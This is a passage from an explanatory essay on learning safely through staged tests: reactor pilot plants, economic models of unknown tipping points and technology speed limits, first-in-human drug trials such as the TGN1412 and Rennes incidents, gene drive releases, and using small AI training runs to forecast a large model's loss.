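RAND continued the work but did not repeat the study on new plants. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to apply the equations to a first-of-a-kind plant. *An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance of the Baseline SRC-I* (Hess, Hayashi and colleagues, 1983) applies them to a proposed coal plant, which can't test their accuracy because nobody had built it. The sample is also limited because the companies chose to take part and RAND left out another 14 projects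 that were missing key data.

### Making a test more accurate

Testing at more than one size lets engineers see a trend. In the cooling example, the mixture is 1°C warmer than the coolant at 1 liter and would be 4.6°C warmer at 100 liters. The mixture would still be stable at 100 liters, so an operator would report that the pilot had gone well. An engineer who measured the difference at both sizes would see that it grows with the cube root of the volume, and would predict a difference of about 21.5°C at 10,000 liters, well past the tipping point.

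Whether a pilot plant reveals a danger at larger scale can therefore depend on what the company measures. Morton's pilot batches showed that people could keep the temperature within limits at up to 425 gallons. To know whether this would hold at 2,000 gallons, the company needed to measure how much heat the reaction released and compare it with how much each reactor could remove. CSB listed this calculation among the engineering work that Morton should have done.

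Testing the mechanism can be more informative than running the process at a larger scale. One sealed test of T2's recipe at a higher temperature could have exposed the second reaction, whereas another 110 batches at normal temperatures would have added little information. Measuring the mechanism also helps when the full-size process differs from the pilot, as it did at MFG, because engineers can recalculate the heat for the new recipe.

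Engineers can also push a small sample until it fails, which shows how close normal operation is to failure. T2 ran its first step at about 177°C, only 22°C below the start of the second reaction, without knowing how small this margin was. The sample must be small enough that its failure harms nobody. CSB ran its tests inside a stronger vessel that could contain a burst cell.

Tests should reproduce the conditions of ordinary use. Impurities can build up when a plant reuses its solvents, but a laboratory batch made from fresh ingredients won't show this. Operators may also be less careful than the researchers who ran the pilot. At Morton, each operator ran the process slightly differently, none had an instrument to measure the flow of cooling water, and the temperature recorder could not read above 150°C, the temperature at which the process was supposed to run.

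Whether another test is worth buying depends on how many mistakes the earlier ones leave. Suppose stage 1 passes every good project but also passes 40 percent of the bad ones. Its accuracy is 80 percent, and the staged plan is worth 8. If the funder adds a pilot plant that costs 10 and catches all remaining bad projects, it pays for the pilot only in the 70 percent of cases that pass stage 1, so the pilot's expected cost is 7. The plan is then worth 20 before that cost and 13 after it. The pilot is worth adding as long as it costs less than about 17, and that limit is higher if passing a bad project could also cause an accident.

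## When is a stage worth running if it can itself cause irreversible harm?

In the two-stage example, the size of the worst outcome did not affect the decision to start, because the funder would stop before reaching it. A *harmful stage*, which can cause damage merely by running, removes this protection because the funder may do irreversible damage while finding out whether to continue.

### The price of an accident

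Suppose stage 1 of that example has a probability q of causing an accident that ends the project and does damage D. The staged plan is then worth

−10 + (1 − q) × 30 − qD = 20 − q(30 + D),

so it is worth starting only if D is below 20/q − 30.

| Chance of an accident in stage 1 | Largest acceptable damage ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 170 |
| 1% | 1,970 |
| 0.1% | 19,970 |
| 0.01% | 199,970 |

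With a 1 percent chance of an accident, the funder should not run stage 1 if the damage would exceed 1,970, which is 197 times the cost of the stage. The risk of an accident raises the expected cost of the stage without changing what it would reveal.

When the possible damage is very large, the decision depends on an accident probability too small to measure by running the stage. If an accident would do damage of 100,000, the stage is worth running only if the chance of one is below about 0.02 percent. Being 95 percent confident of that would take about 15,000 runs without an accident. By the same calculation, the 174 batches that T2 Laboratories made before its explosion ruled out only an accident rate above about 1.7 percent per batch. Researchers therefore have to estimate the chance of a rare accident mostly by studying how it could happen.

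The calculation also assumes the funder cares about all the damage. A company that would have to pay for only a tenth of it would run the stage unless the damage exceeded 19,700. If the damage is between 1,970 and 19,700, the stage is worth running for the company but not for society as a whole.

### Where a dangerous project belongs in the order

In Weitzman's rule for choosing among rival projects, 1 − β can stand for the chance of an accident instead of the discount for delay. Such an accident wipes out all rewards, including those the searcher has already found.

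Take a project that costs c to investigate and pays R with probability p. If an accident also does damage D to others, the reservation price solves z = −c + β[pR + (1 − p)z] − (1 − β)D, which gives

**z = (βpR − c − (1 − β)D) / (1 − β + βp).**

The damage acts like an extra cost of (1 − β)D, so Weitzman's proof still applies. The table uses a project that costs 5 and has a 50% chance of paying 100.

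| Chance of an accident | Damage to others | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 |
| 10% | 0 | 73 |
| 1% | 0 | 88 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 68 |
| 1% | 4,450 | 0 |

A dangerous project belongs later in the order because success on another project may make it unnecessary. If a searcher has the safe version of this project and a version with a 10 percent chance of an accident, starting with the safe one is worth 65 and starting with the dangerous one is worth about 60. Starting with the safe one lets her avoid running the dangerous one half of the time.

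A wider spread of rewards has the opposite effect. The earlier long shot had a 10 percent chance of a reward of 500 and a reservation price of 300, compared with 60 for the safer alternative. If investigating the long shot carried a 10 percent chance of an accident, its reservation price would fall to 132. At about 23 percent, it would fall to 60, the same as the safer alternative. Anyone following Weitzman's advice to investigate long shots early therefore needs to check how dangerous the investigation is.

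He also showed that a classic puzzle, the *gold-mining problem*, is a special case of his model. A miner has one machine and several mines. Mine i contains an amount of gold Gᵢ, and the machine breaks down for good with probability qᵢ after digging it out. To collect the most gold on average, the miner should always choose the remaining mine with the highest Gᵢ/qᵢ.

For example, suppose one mine holds 100 units of gold with a 20 percent chance of a breakdown, and another holds 60 with a 10 percent chance. Their ratios of gold to breakdown probability are 500 and 600, so the miner should start with the smaller mine. This yields 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 150 units on average, while the other order yields 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 148. The miner loses only the gold still in the ground when a breakdown occurs, which is a reason to leave riskier digging until less gold remains.

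If a breakdown also did damage D outside the mines, each mine's price would be G/q − D, so the order of digging would stay the same but the miner would stop sooner. With damage of 550, she should dig only the smaller mine.

### A limit that nobody can see

Many dangerous activities consist of raising a level, such as the amount of water pumped from a coastal well or the number of fish caught each year. Suppose disaster strikes if the level passes some limit, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The benefit equals the final level, but crossing the limit destroys all of it and costs another 20. Aiming for level x is worth

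x(1 − x/100) − 20(x/100) = 0.8x − x²/100,

which is highest at x = 40, where it equals 16.

Suppose the level has reached 20 without a disaster. The limit must lie between 20 and 100, and going on to 40 is worth 25 on average, compared with 20 for stopping there. The best target is still 40, because the original plan went past 20 only if 20 was safe. The chance of disaster on the way from the start to 40 is 40 percent, whether it takes one step or forty.

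In *Threatening Thresholds*, Diekert (2015) proved a version of this result for people who share a natural resource that collapses if they use too much of it. They know that their present use is safe but not how much more would be. If they should increase their use at all, they should do so only once, at the start. Diekert compares the problem to walking toward a cliff edge when it is "pitch-dark". Each step shows only whether the walker has fallen, not how close the edge is, so splitting the distance into several steps merely delays the benefit.

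In Diekert's model, people who already have a lot to lose should take a smaller step. For one simple measure of benefit, if next year's benefit counts 90 percent as much as this year's and the limit could be anywhere between 0 and 100, people starting from zero should go to 37. Those starting from 20 should go to about 36, and those already above 36 should stay where they are.

This approach goes back at least to 1976, when the economist Murray Kemp studied how to eat a cake of unknown size. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied it to natural catastrophes in the 1990s. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) reaches a similar result for a fixed but unknown threshold. The best policy is to choose one level and keep to it, and this level does not depend on how heavily the decision maker discounts the future.

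Diekert finds that several users deciding separately tend to take a larger step together than a single planner would, because each keeps the gain from using more but all share the risk. If the step turns out to be safe, they should stay at the new level, as the planner would. But if each expects the others to use up the resource immediately, each has a reason to do the same.

### When small steps help

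Small steps can help if the harm depends on how far the level goes past the limit. Diekert contrasts his model with economist Rafael Rob's, in which an industry adds capacity without knowing how much customers will buy. Building slightly too much costs little, so the industry should expand gradually.

In the numerical example, suppose each unit beyond the limit causes a loss of 2 and crossing the limit does no other damage. A single jump is worth at most 17, which comes from aiming for 33. Going up one unit at a time until the limit appears is worth about 49, ignoring the time this takes, because the average overshoot is only half a unit.

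Small steps can also help if there is a warning before the disaster. For example, the original version, in which crossing the limit destroys everything, could include an alarm that sounds when the level is within 10 of it.

| Alarm | Steps | Plan | Average value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any size | Stop at 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Within 10 of the limit | Very small | Stop when the alarm sounds | 40.5 | 0% |
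| Within 10 of the limit | 20 at a time | Stop when the alarm sounds, or at 60 | 24 | 30% |

If there is an alarm and it stays silent, the next 10 units are safe. When there is no alarm, surviving a stage doesn't show this. Steps shorter than 10 can't cross the limit without setting off the alarm first, but a step of 20 can go from a level where the alarm is silent to one beyond the limit.

An alarm that may be broken is much less useful. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it will never sound, and nobody can tell whether it works. Continuing in small steps until it sounds is then worth only about 28, while stopping at level 73 even if it is still silent is worth about 32. Continued silence suggests that the limit is higher, but it also makes a broken alarm more likely. If the alarm is still silent at level 80, the chance that it is broken has risen from one in five to one in three.

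Warnings can also lead a sensible decision maker to take more risk. If crossing caused an additional loss of 100 instead of 20, the best plan without an alarm would be to stay at zero, with no chance of disaster. With the unreliable alarm, the best plan is to go as high as 60 if no warning comes, which is worth about 22 but has a 12 percent chance of disaster.

Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions*, found the same tension in a model of ecosystems that can collapse. A summary from the researchers' institute at the University of Augsburg, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, explains that a manager with a warning system should begin more cautiously and then take larger risks if no warning comes. The total risk can be higher than without the system. Setting the alarm's sensitivity therefore means choosing between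 the greatest economic gain and the greatest reduction in risk.

Real warning signs can also mislead or come too late. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that the statistical signs of an approaching tipping point can appear when there is no tipping point. Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025), in *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*, found that if conditions change quickly, the signs appear only after the tipping point has passed. Changing conditions too quickly can therefore make a warning useless, just as taking too large a step can.

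For a warning to prevent harm, people must also act on it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups cooperated more and avoided catastrophe more often, though not reliably, when a signal located the threshold to within 10 percent. A signal that located it only to within 30 percent did not help.

A decision maker can also learn safely if similar situations have similar results. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a system that chooses whether to act or do nothing in each new situation. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0, while acting has a payoff of at most 1, with no lower limit. The system is given that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the payoff can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

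Suppose a system earns 1 by acting in a familiar situation, and the payoff falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from that situation. Acting at a distance of 10 can't lose anything, and acting at a distance of 50 can lose at most 4, so the system can explore outward with a known maximum loss. Liaw and Plaut proved that always acting in the first situation, no matter how unfamiliar it is, can lead to an infinite average loss. They also proved that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the system can't safely learn which ones are beneficial and has no better choice than to do nothing.

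### Harm that arrives late

In the examples so far, disaster strikes as soon as the level passes the limit. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) consider a disaster that begins when the level passes an unknown limit but becomes visible only after a random delay. They compare this to a skater on thinning ice, who may have time to turn back after the first crack, before the ice gives way. In their model, however, the decision maker gets no such warning.

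Waiting after a step provides information, because the longer no disaster appears, the less likely it is that the step set one off. Suppose a step has a 20 percent chance of setting off a disaster, and a disaster already under way has a 10 percent chance of becoming visible each month. After 12 months with no visible disaster, the chance that one is under way falls to about 7 percent.

| Quiet months since the step | Chance that a disaster is on its way |
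|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 24 | 2% |

Liski and Salanié call this probability the *legacy* of the past. It depends on both the current level and when the steps happened. Someone who reached the current level quickly should be more worried than someone who reached it slowly, because fewer months have passed without incident since the recent steps.

The right response to a high legacy depends on whether reducing the level would make a coming disaster less severe. If it would not, a decision maker who thinks disaster is likely should raise the level further than they otherwise would and enjoy the benefits while they last. If it would, the right response can be to cut the level sharply, wait while the legacy falls, and then raise the level again. In a pandemic that might overwhelm hospitals, this could mean an early, strict lockdown, followed by a period in which infections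 return to or exceed their earlier level.

In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) reach a related conclusion from a model in which passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely but not certain. Surviving for some time is then evidence that the tipping point is further away. This is consistent with the earlier result that survival teaches nothing useful, because that result assumes harm follows immediately.

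### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

If the dangers of a technology show up gradually among the people already using it, expanding its use produces evidence faster but commits more people before the evidence is in. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models this tradeoff for a technology that either works well or doesn't, and whose adopters can't reverse their decision.

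In one model, the amount of evidence depends on the number of adopters multiplied by time, so a trial with a quarter as many adopters takes four times as long to reveal as much. Without any adoption, there is no evidence to learn from. A planner who doubts the technology should therefore usually allow more adoption than if no evidence were coming, to find out whether the doubts are justified. An optimistic planner should usually allow less, because waiting for evidence could prevent a large mistake. In either case, adoption should expand only when the planner's confidence in the technology reaches a new high.

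Laiho and colleagues find that people who decide for themselves adopt too slowly. Each would like others to go first and ignores the value of the evidence their own adoption would give everyone else. This result assumes that adopters bear the losses themselves. A company whose technology could injure other people has a reason to go too fast.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company, for example an AI developer, that decides how far to scale up a technology over time and can't reverse earlier steps. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more or loses less from the technology than society does. The paper places Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) among earlier models of regulation in which people learn only by waiting, and Gans (2025) among those in which they learn only by doing. Its own model includes both kinds of learning.

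One proposal is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The company can stay below the cap and pays no tax for approaching it.

For example, suppose scaling up would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 6 if it is harmful. If the regulator considers these equally likely, allowing it is worth 2 on average. The company would bear only half of the loss, so it holds back only if it believes, from its own information, that the chance of harm is above 77 percent. Society would prefer to hold back above 62.5 percent. Whenever the company holds back, society therefore benefits too, and the average result can't be worse than 2, whatever the company knows.

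Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit, where the worst case is taken over all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind that it might have. They also proved that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

A worst-case guarantee still allows some bad decisions. In the example, a company that puts the chance of harm at 70 percent would go ahead, although society would be better off if it stopped. The cap also depends on the regulator's estimate of the possible gains and losses, which for a new technology may be little better than a guess. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

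### Step hazard and state hazard

How much a pause helps depends on the kind of danger. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a new level, and *state hazard* is the danger of each month spent at a level. The unknown limit in the earlier example is pure step hazard, because a level that has proved safe stays safe. T2's explosion involved both, because the jump to a much larger reactor created the danger of a runaway reaction and every batch exposed the plant to it again.

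| Time spent at the new level | Step hazard of 10%, no state hazard | State hazard of 1% a month, no step hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 1% |
| 1 year | 10% | 11% |
| 5 years | 10% | 45% |

Economists have usually modeled one kind of danger or the other. Liski and Salanié contrast the unknown-threshold approach, in which a decision maker who has survived so far knows that she is safe where she is, with the hazard-rate approach, in which the catastrophe is bound to happen and policy can only delay it or make it less severe. Diekert objects to the hazard-rate approach because it typically implies that even stopping the activity can't prevent the disaster. This objection is weaker if the monthly danger falls to zero when activity is low enough, as it does when a company shuts down a reactor.

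A company can pause indefinitely without adding to the danger under pure step hazard, but under state hazard the risk continues while the company stays at a dangerous level. It should then move to a safer level, whether that means going back or going forward.

Suppose the present level has a state hazard of 1 percent a month. The next level has none, but moving to it has a step hazard of 5 percent, and each month of study before the move halves that hazard. Waiting one month reduces the step hazard by 2.5 points and waiting a second reduces it by another 1.25, each more than the 1 percent risk of staying another month. A third month would reduce it by only about 0.6 points. The company should wait two months and then move, for a total risk of about 3.2 percent. If study reduced the step hazard by only a tenth each month, the company should move immediately.

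Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, for example because researchers find a remedy or governments pass suitable laws. They assume that harms are harder to remedy at larger scales, so waiting at a small scale provides time to prepare as well as information. The adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in the same worst-case sense.

### The case against delay

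Delay can do more harm than it prevents. If each month without a technology forgoes a benefit of 2, and an accident would do damage of 1,000, then a month of study is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. The lost benefit may be lives saved, as it was during Covid-19 vaccine testing, when more time spent checking for side effects left people exposed to the disease for longer.

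A pause may also provide very little information. In the model by Laiho and colleagues, the evidence comes from existing adopters, so a pause before anyone has adopted the technology provides none. In Diekert's model, harm follows immediately or not at all, so a pause at a level that has proved safe provides no information about the next level. Supporters of a pause should therefore be able to name what they expect to learn or repair during it.

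A pause can make the next step more dangerous if the work resumes with a jump to catch up. In the example with the alarm, steps of 20 had a 30 percent chance of disaster, while steps shorter than 10 had none. A pause by one of several rivals may also have little effect on total risk if the others carry on.

These objections are weakest when the possible damage is large and permanent. A funder who waits too long can usually still go ahead later, losing only the benefits of the delay, but one who goes ahead too soon may not be able to undo the damage. In the stage 1 example, a funder who turned the stage down would lose 20 if it was safe. A funder who ran it with a 1 percent chance of doing damage of 100,000 would lose about 980 on average.

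## How are stages that can injure people run in practice?

For decades, drug companies have run stages that can injure participants. Phase I, a new drug's first trial in people, often enrolls healthy volunteers, who bear the risk without any medical benefit.

Serious harm is rare in Phase I trials. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues pooled 394 of Pfizer's Phase I trials and found 34 serious adverse events among 11,028 participants, about 0.3 percent, and no deaths. In roughly the 50 years before 2018, 12 people died in Phase I trials worldwide, five of them possibly because of the drug.

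Cancer trials are more dangerous, because the drugs are often toxic at useful doses and the participants are already ill. In 2022, Dai Chihara and colleagues reported on 13,847 patients in early trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Treatment had killed 0.7 percent of the patients, and about 12 percent had responded to it.

A single trial reveals little about such rare harm. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 Bayer trials in which 370 men took the drug, or about 31 per trial. As with T2's 174 batches, seeing no serious reaction in 31 people rules out only a fairly high rate, here one above about 9 percent.

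### Choosing the first dose

Researchers usually begin with the highest dose that causes no visible harm in animals, the *no observed adverse effect level*. They convert it to a human dose and divide by a safety factor.

Rats were the species most sensitive to BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, and they showed no harm at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day for three months. Small animals clear drugs faster than people do, so the standard conversion multiplies a rat's dose per kilogram by 0.16, which gives 96 mg for a 60 kg person. The trial started at 0.25 mg, about 1/400 of that amount, according to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by experts convened by the French medicines agency, ANSM.

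This method fails if people are much more sensitive than animals. Researchers can instead estimate, partly from tests on human cells, the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people (the *minimal anticipated biological effect level*). Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to be active, with a safety factor lowering the starting dose further.

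Starting at a lower dose takes longer. If researchers double the dose at each step, starting 100 times lower adds about seven steps. Patients with advanced cancer might then receive doses too weak to help them, so the agency accepts that a very low starting dose may be wrong for some patients.

### Raising the dose

Researchers give each dose to a small group, called a *cohort*, and review the results before giving a higher dose to the next. In cancer trials they usually look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The traditional method is the *3+3 design*:

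1. Give the dose to three patients and wait, usually three or four weeks.
2. If none has a severe side effect, give the next dose up to three new patients.
3. If one does, give the same dose to three more. Move up only if none of these three has a severe side effect.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, stop raising the dose. The dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose, usually after six patients have taken it.

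If a dose causes severe side effects with probability p, the chance of moving up is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

| Chance of a severe side effect | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The design is easy to follow, but a dose that severely harms 40 percent of patients still passes nearly a third of the time. The design also does not use results from other doses.

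John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the *continual reassessment method* in 1990, which uses all the results so far to choose the next dose. Researchers choose a target, such as a 25 percent chance of a severe side effect, and assume a curve linking dose to risk. After each result they update the curve and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

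Suppose researchers guess that four doses carry risks of 4, 9, 25 and 49 percent. They think it equally likely that the true risks are higher (20, 30, 50 and 70 percent) or lower (0.2, 0.8, 6 and 24 percent). They then give dose 2 to three patients.

| Severe side effects at dose 2 | Estimated risk, doses 1 to 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, 9%, 20%, 41% | 3 |
| One of three | 14%, 22%, 40%, 62% | 2 |
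| Two of three | 18%, 28%, 47%, 68% | 2 |

In the last row, the method recommends repeating a dose that has just harmed two patients out of three, whereas the 3+3 design would stop. All three curves put the risk of dose 2 at 30 percent or less, so the method attributes the result mostly to chance. Trials that use the method therefore usually add safety limits, such as starting at the lowest dose and never skipping a dose level.

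### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly activated T cells, which help control the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received the drug and two received a placebo.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes how each of the six men received 0.1 mg per kilogram of the drug, in infusions that began ten minutes apart. Severe headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, so most or all of the men had received the drug before anyone showed symptoms. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care. All survived, but doctors had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*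 (2006).

Slides published by PMDA, Japan's medicines regulator, show that the dose was 500 times lower than the level that had not harmed monkeys. But later calculations suggested that it would occupy about 90 percent of the receptors the drug acts on. The review *Living in LALA land?* explains that scientists later attributed the monkeys' mild response partly to differences between monkey and human T cells.

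The British regulator at first blamed the drug, not the trial's design. In *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, a BMJ news report, the medical professor Joe Collier objected that dosing the men one at a time could have reduced the number of serious injuries. A government expert group led by Gordon Duff agreed that the drug's intended action had caused the reaction, but made 22 recommendations for changing trials, including getting outside advice on risky drugs, calculating the first dose in several ways, and giving that dose to one person first. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007.

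### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Before January 2016, 84 volunteers had taken either single doses of up to 100 mg or ten daily doses of up to 20 mg. None had a severe reaction, according to *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016).

On January 6, six more volunteers in Rennes, France, began taking 50 mg a day, all at the same time. One went to the hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The next morning, the other five took a sixth dose while doctors were still waiting for the first volunteer's brain scan. The first volunteer died. Two others had problems with coordination and memory when they left the hospital, two had mild symptoms, and one had no symptoms that doctors could link to the drug.

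The French committee found the first dose cautious but criticized the later increases. Animal data had suggested that 10 to 40 mg would block FAAH completely, but 5 mg almost did so in people. Higher doses could block little more, yet nobody revised the plan to go up to 100 mg. The increase from 20 to 50 mg was also proportionally larger than the earlier ones, and the decision to make it relied on blood measurements from the 10 mg group.

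*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators later concluded that the drug had caused the injuries by acting on something other than FAAH. If so, stopping at the dose that fully blocked FAAH would have avoided the injuries while giving up almost nothing.

### What the guideline now requires

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline after Rennes, and the new version took effect in February 2018. Companies can depart from much of it if they give a scientific reason.

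The agency asks companies to keep the first dose small and to set a maximum dose in advance, normally within the range where the drug has its intended effect. Dose increases should be smaller where a slightly higher dose has a much larger effect. Otherwise the first sign of trouble may be a severe injury, as it was in London.

In each cohort, one volunteer should receive the drug first, and the rest should wait long enough for reactions to appear. The company must also review the previous cohort's results before raising the dose. In London, a gap of two hours would probably have limited the injuries to one man. In Rennes, the harm took five days to appear, so even with a two-day gap the others would already have started taking the drug. But each would have taken only 150 mg, less than the total of 200 mg that each member of the 20 mg group had taken safely over ten days.

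Companies must also write the stopping rule before the trial begins. For healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two members of a cohort, if the drug might be responsible. The Rennes protocol required severe reactions in four of eight volunteers before dosing stopped, and two of the eight were taking a placebo. If a dose severely harmed 30 percent of those who took it, at least four of the six volunteers on the drug would be harmed only 7 percent of the time, but at least one would be harmed 88 percent of the time. The strict rule causes few false alarms, because at the rate in Pfizer's trials, a cohort of six would have a serious event about 2 percent of the time.

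Even a strict rule depends on who decides whether the drug caused the harm. Biotrial, the company running the Rennes trial, did not at first think the drug could have caused the first volunteer's illness, so it gave the others another dose. The agency asks companies to consider putting independent experts on the committee that reviews the results, but does not require it.

Large late-stage trials usually have an independent board that can see the results while the trial is running and recommend stopping it. In December 2006, the board for Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of similar size. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. Pfizer immediately stopped the trial, which had about 15,000 patients. Without the board, Pfizer would have had to look at the results itself or wait until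 the trial ended.

Finally, the agency requires trained staff and emergency equipment on site, ready access to intensive care, and an antidote if one exists. The London trial took place on hospital grounds, which is probably one reason all six men survived. Even so, they first received steroids more than five hours after the infusions, and an outside laboratory analyzed their blood too late to guide early treatment.

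### Releases that can spread

A drug trial mainly endangers the people who take the drug, but releasing a genetically modified organism can affect people and wildlife outside the trial. The European Union regulates such releases under *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). The directive's preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if the earlier steps indicate that the next one is safe. A new crop typically goes from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then to small field trials, larger field trials, and finally the market. Developers must test it in the ecosystems it could affect before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

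Staged testing works best if the organism stays where researchers put it, so that they can destroy a field trial that goes wrong. But a *gene drive* is designed to spread. It passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, while an ordinary gene passes to about half. Scientists hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, or to make the mosquitoes unable to transmit it.

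If every mosquito with the drive passes it to all its offspring, the drive doesn't harm the mosquito, and mating is random, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation.

| Generations since release | Share with the drive, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 64% | 10% |
| 12 | 98% | 34% |
| 15 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

Making the release ten times smaller delays the spread by only three or four generations, or a few months. Distance, dry seasons and any harm to the mosquito would slow it in practice, but a small first release can still become a large one without anyone deciding to continue.

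*Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, a set of recommendations published in 2018, noted that the gene drives it covered are meant to keep spreading after releases stop and would be hard to remove if they proved harmful. It therefore treated field testing as a continuum of expanding releases instead of separate phases. But *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, a review published in 2022, found that nobody had yet studied a gene drive organism in the open. It emphasized thorough laboratory safety testing and a risk assessment before any field study.

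*The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* reports that one gene drive wiped out the whole mosquito population in large indoor cages built to resemble natural conditions. Cage tests can show whether a drive spreads and whether mosquitoes become resistant to it, but not how it affects the animals that eat mosquitoes or how far it travels in the wild.

Researchers are also developing gene drives that fade out over time, or that spread only once they are common in the local population. A trial of these drives could have a small first stage, because scientists could end it by stopping releases or adding ordinary mosquitoes. But these drives would need much larger and more frequent releases to cover a continent where malaria kills more than half a million people a year. Some researchers have proposed a second drive that would overwrite a harmful first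 one, but it would also have to spread through the wild, so it could not be tested in a small first stage either.

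## What does a smaller AI system reveal about a larger one?

An AI developer has the same problem as a chemical company that must design a reactor from laboratory tests. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text during a *training run*, which can keep tens of thousands of specialized chips busy for months. Developers can usually afford to train a large model only once, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), so they have to choose its settings beforehand. They therefore do small training runs first and use the results to decide whether to pay for a large one and how to set it up. Researchers measure the size of a run by its *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

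### Forecasting the average error

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, and its *loss* is the average of these errors over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2.5 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8 percent, and a model with a loss of 1.76 gives it about 17 percent.

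Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the compute grow. Researchers call such a curve a *scaling law*. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, it is

**L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).**

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A and α are positive constants that a developer estimates from small runs.

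Suppose a developer trains three pilot models, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.14 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.76 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20, and the second lowers it by 0.16, four-fifths as much. If each further increase achieves four-fifths as much as the one before, further increases will together lower the loss by another 0.64, toward a floor of 1.50. After four more increases, the loss will be 1.76, still 0.26 above the floor. The three pilots together used about one nine-thousandth as much compute as the run being forecast would need.

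Small errors in the pilots become larger errors in the forecast. If the third pilot's loss had been 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same calculation would put the floor at 1.70 and raise the forecast by 0.08, to 1.84.

The chip company Cerebras trained models with up to 6.7 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and used them to forecast the loss of a model with 13 billion. This was a short extrapolation, to about four times as much compute. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that the actual loss was within 0.5 percent of the forecast.

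*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. OpenAI fitted a formula relating loss to compute, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very close to the final loss. OpenAI did not publish how much compute the models used, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

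In the terms of the Roberts–Weitzman rule, developing a large AI system is a project whose learning comes early, as when engineers test an aircraft design in a wind tunnel. By training smaller systems first, a developer can remove most of its uncertainty about the large system's loss for a tiny part of the cost of training it.

### When small runs gave the wrong advice

Kaplan and colleagues also used their small runs to work out how to allocate more compute. They advised putting most of any increase into bigger models and increasing the training data much less. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text.

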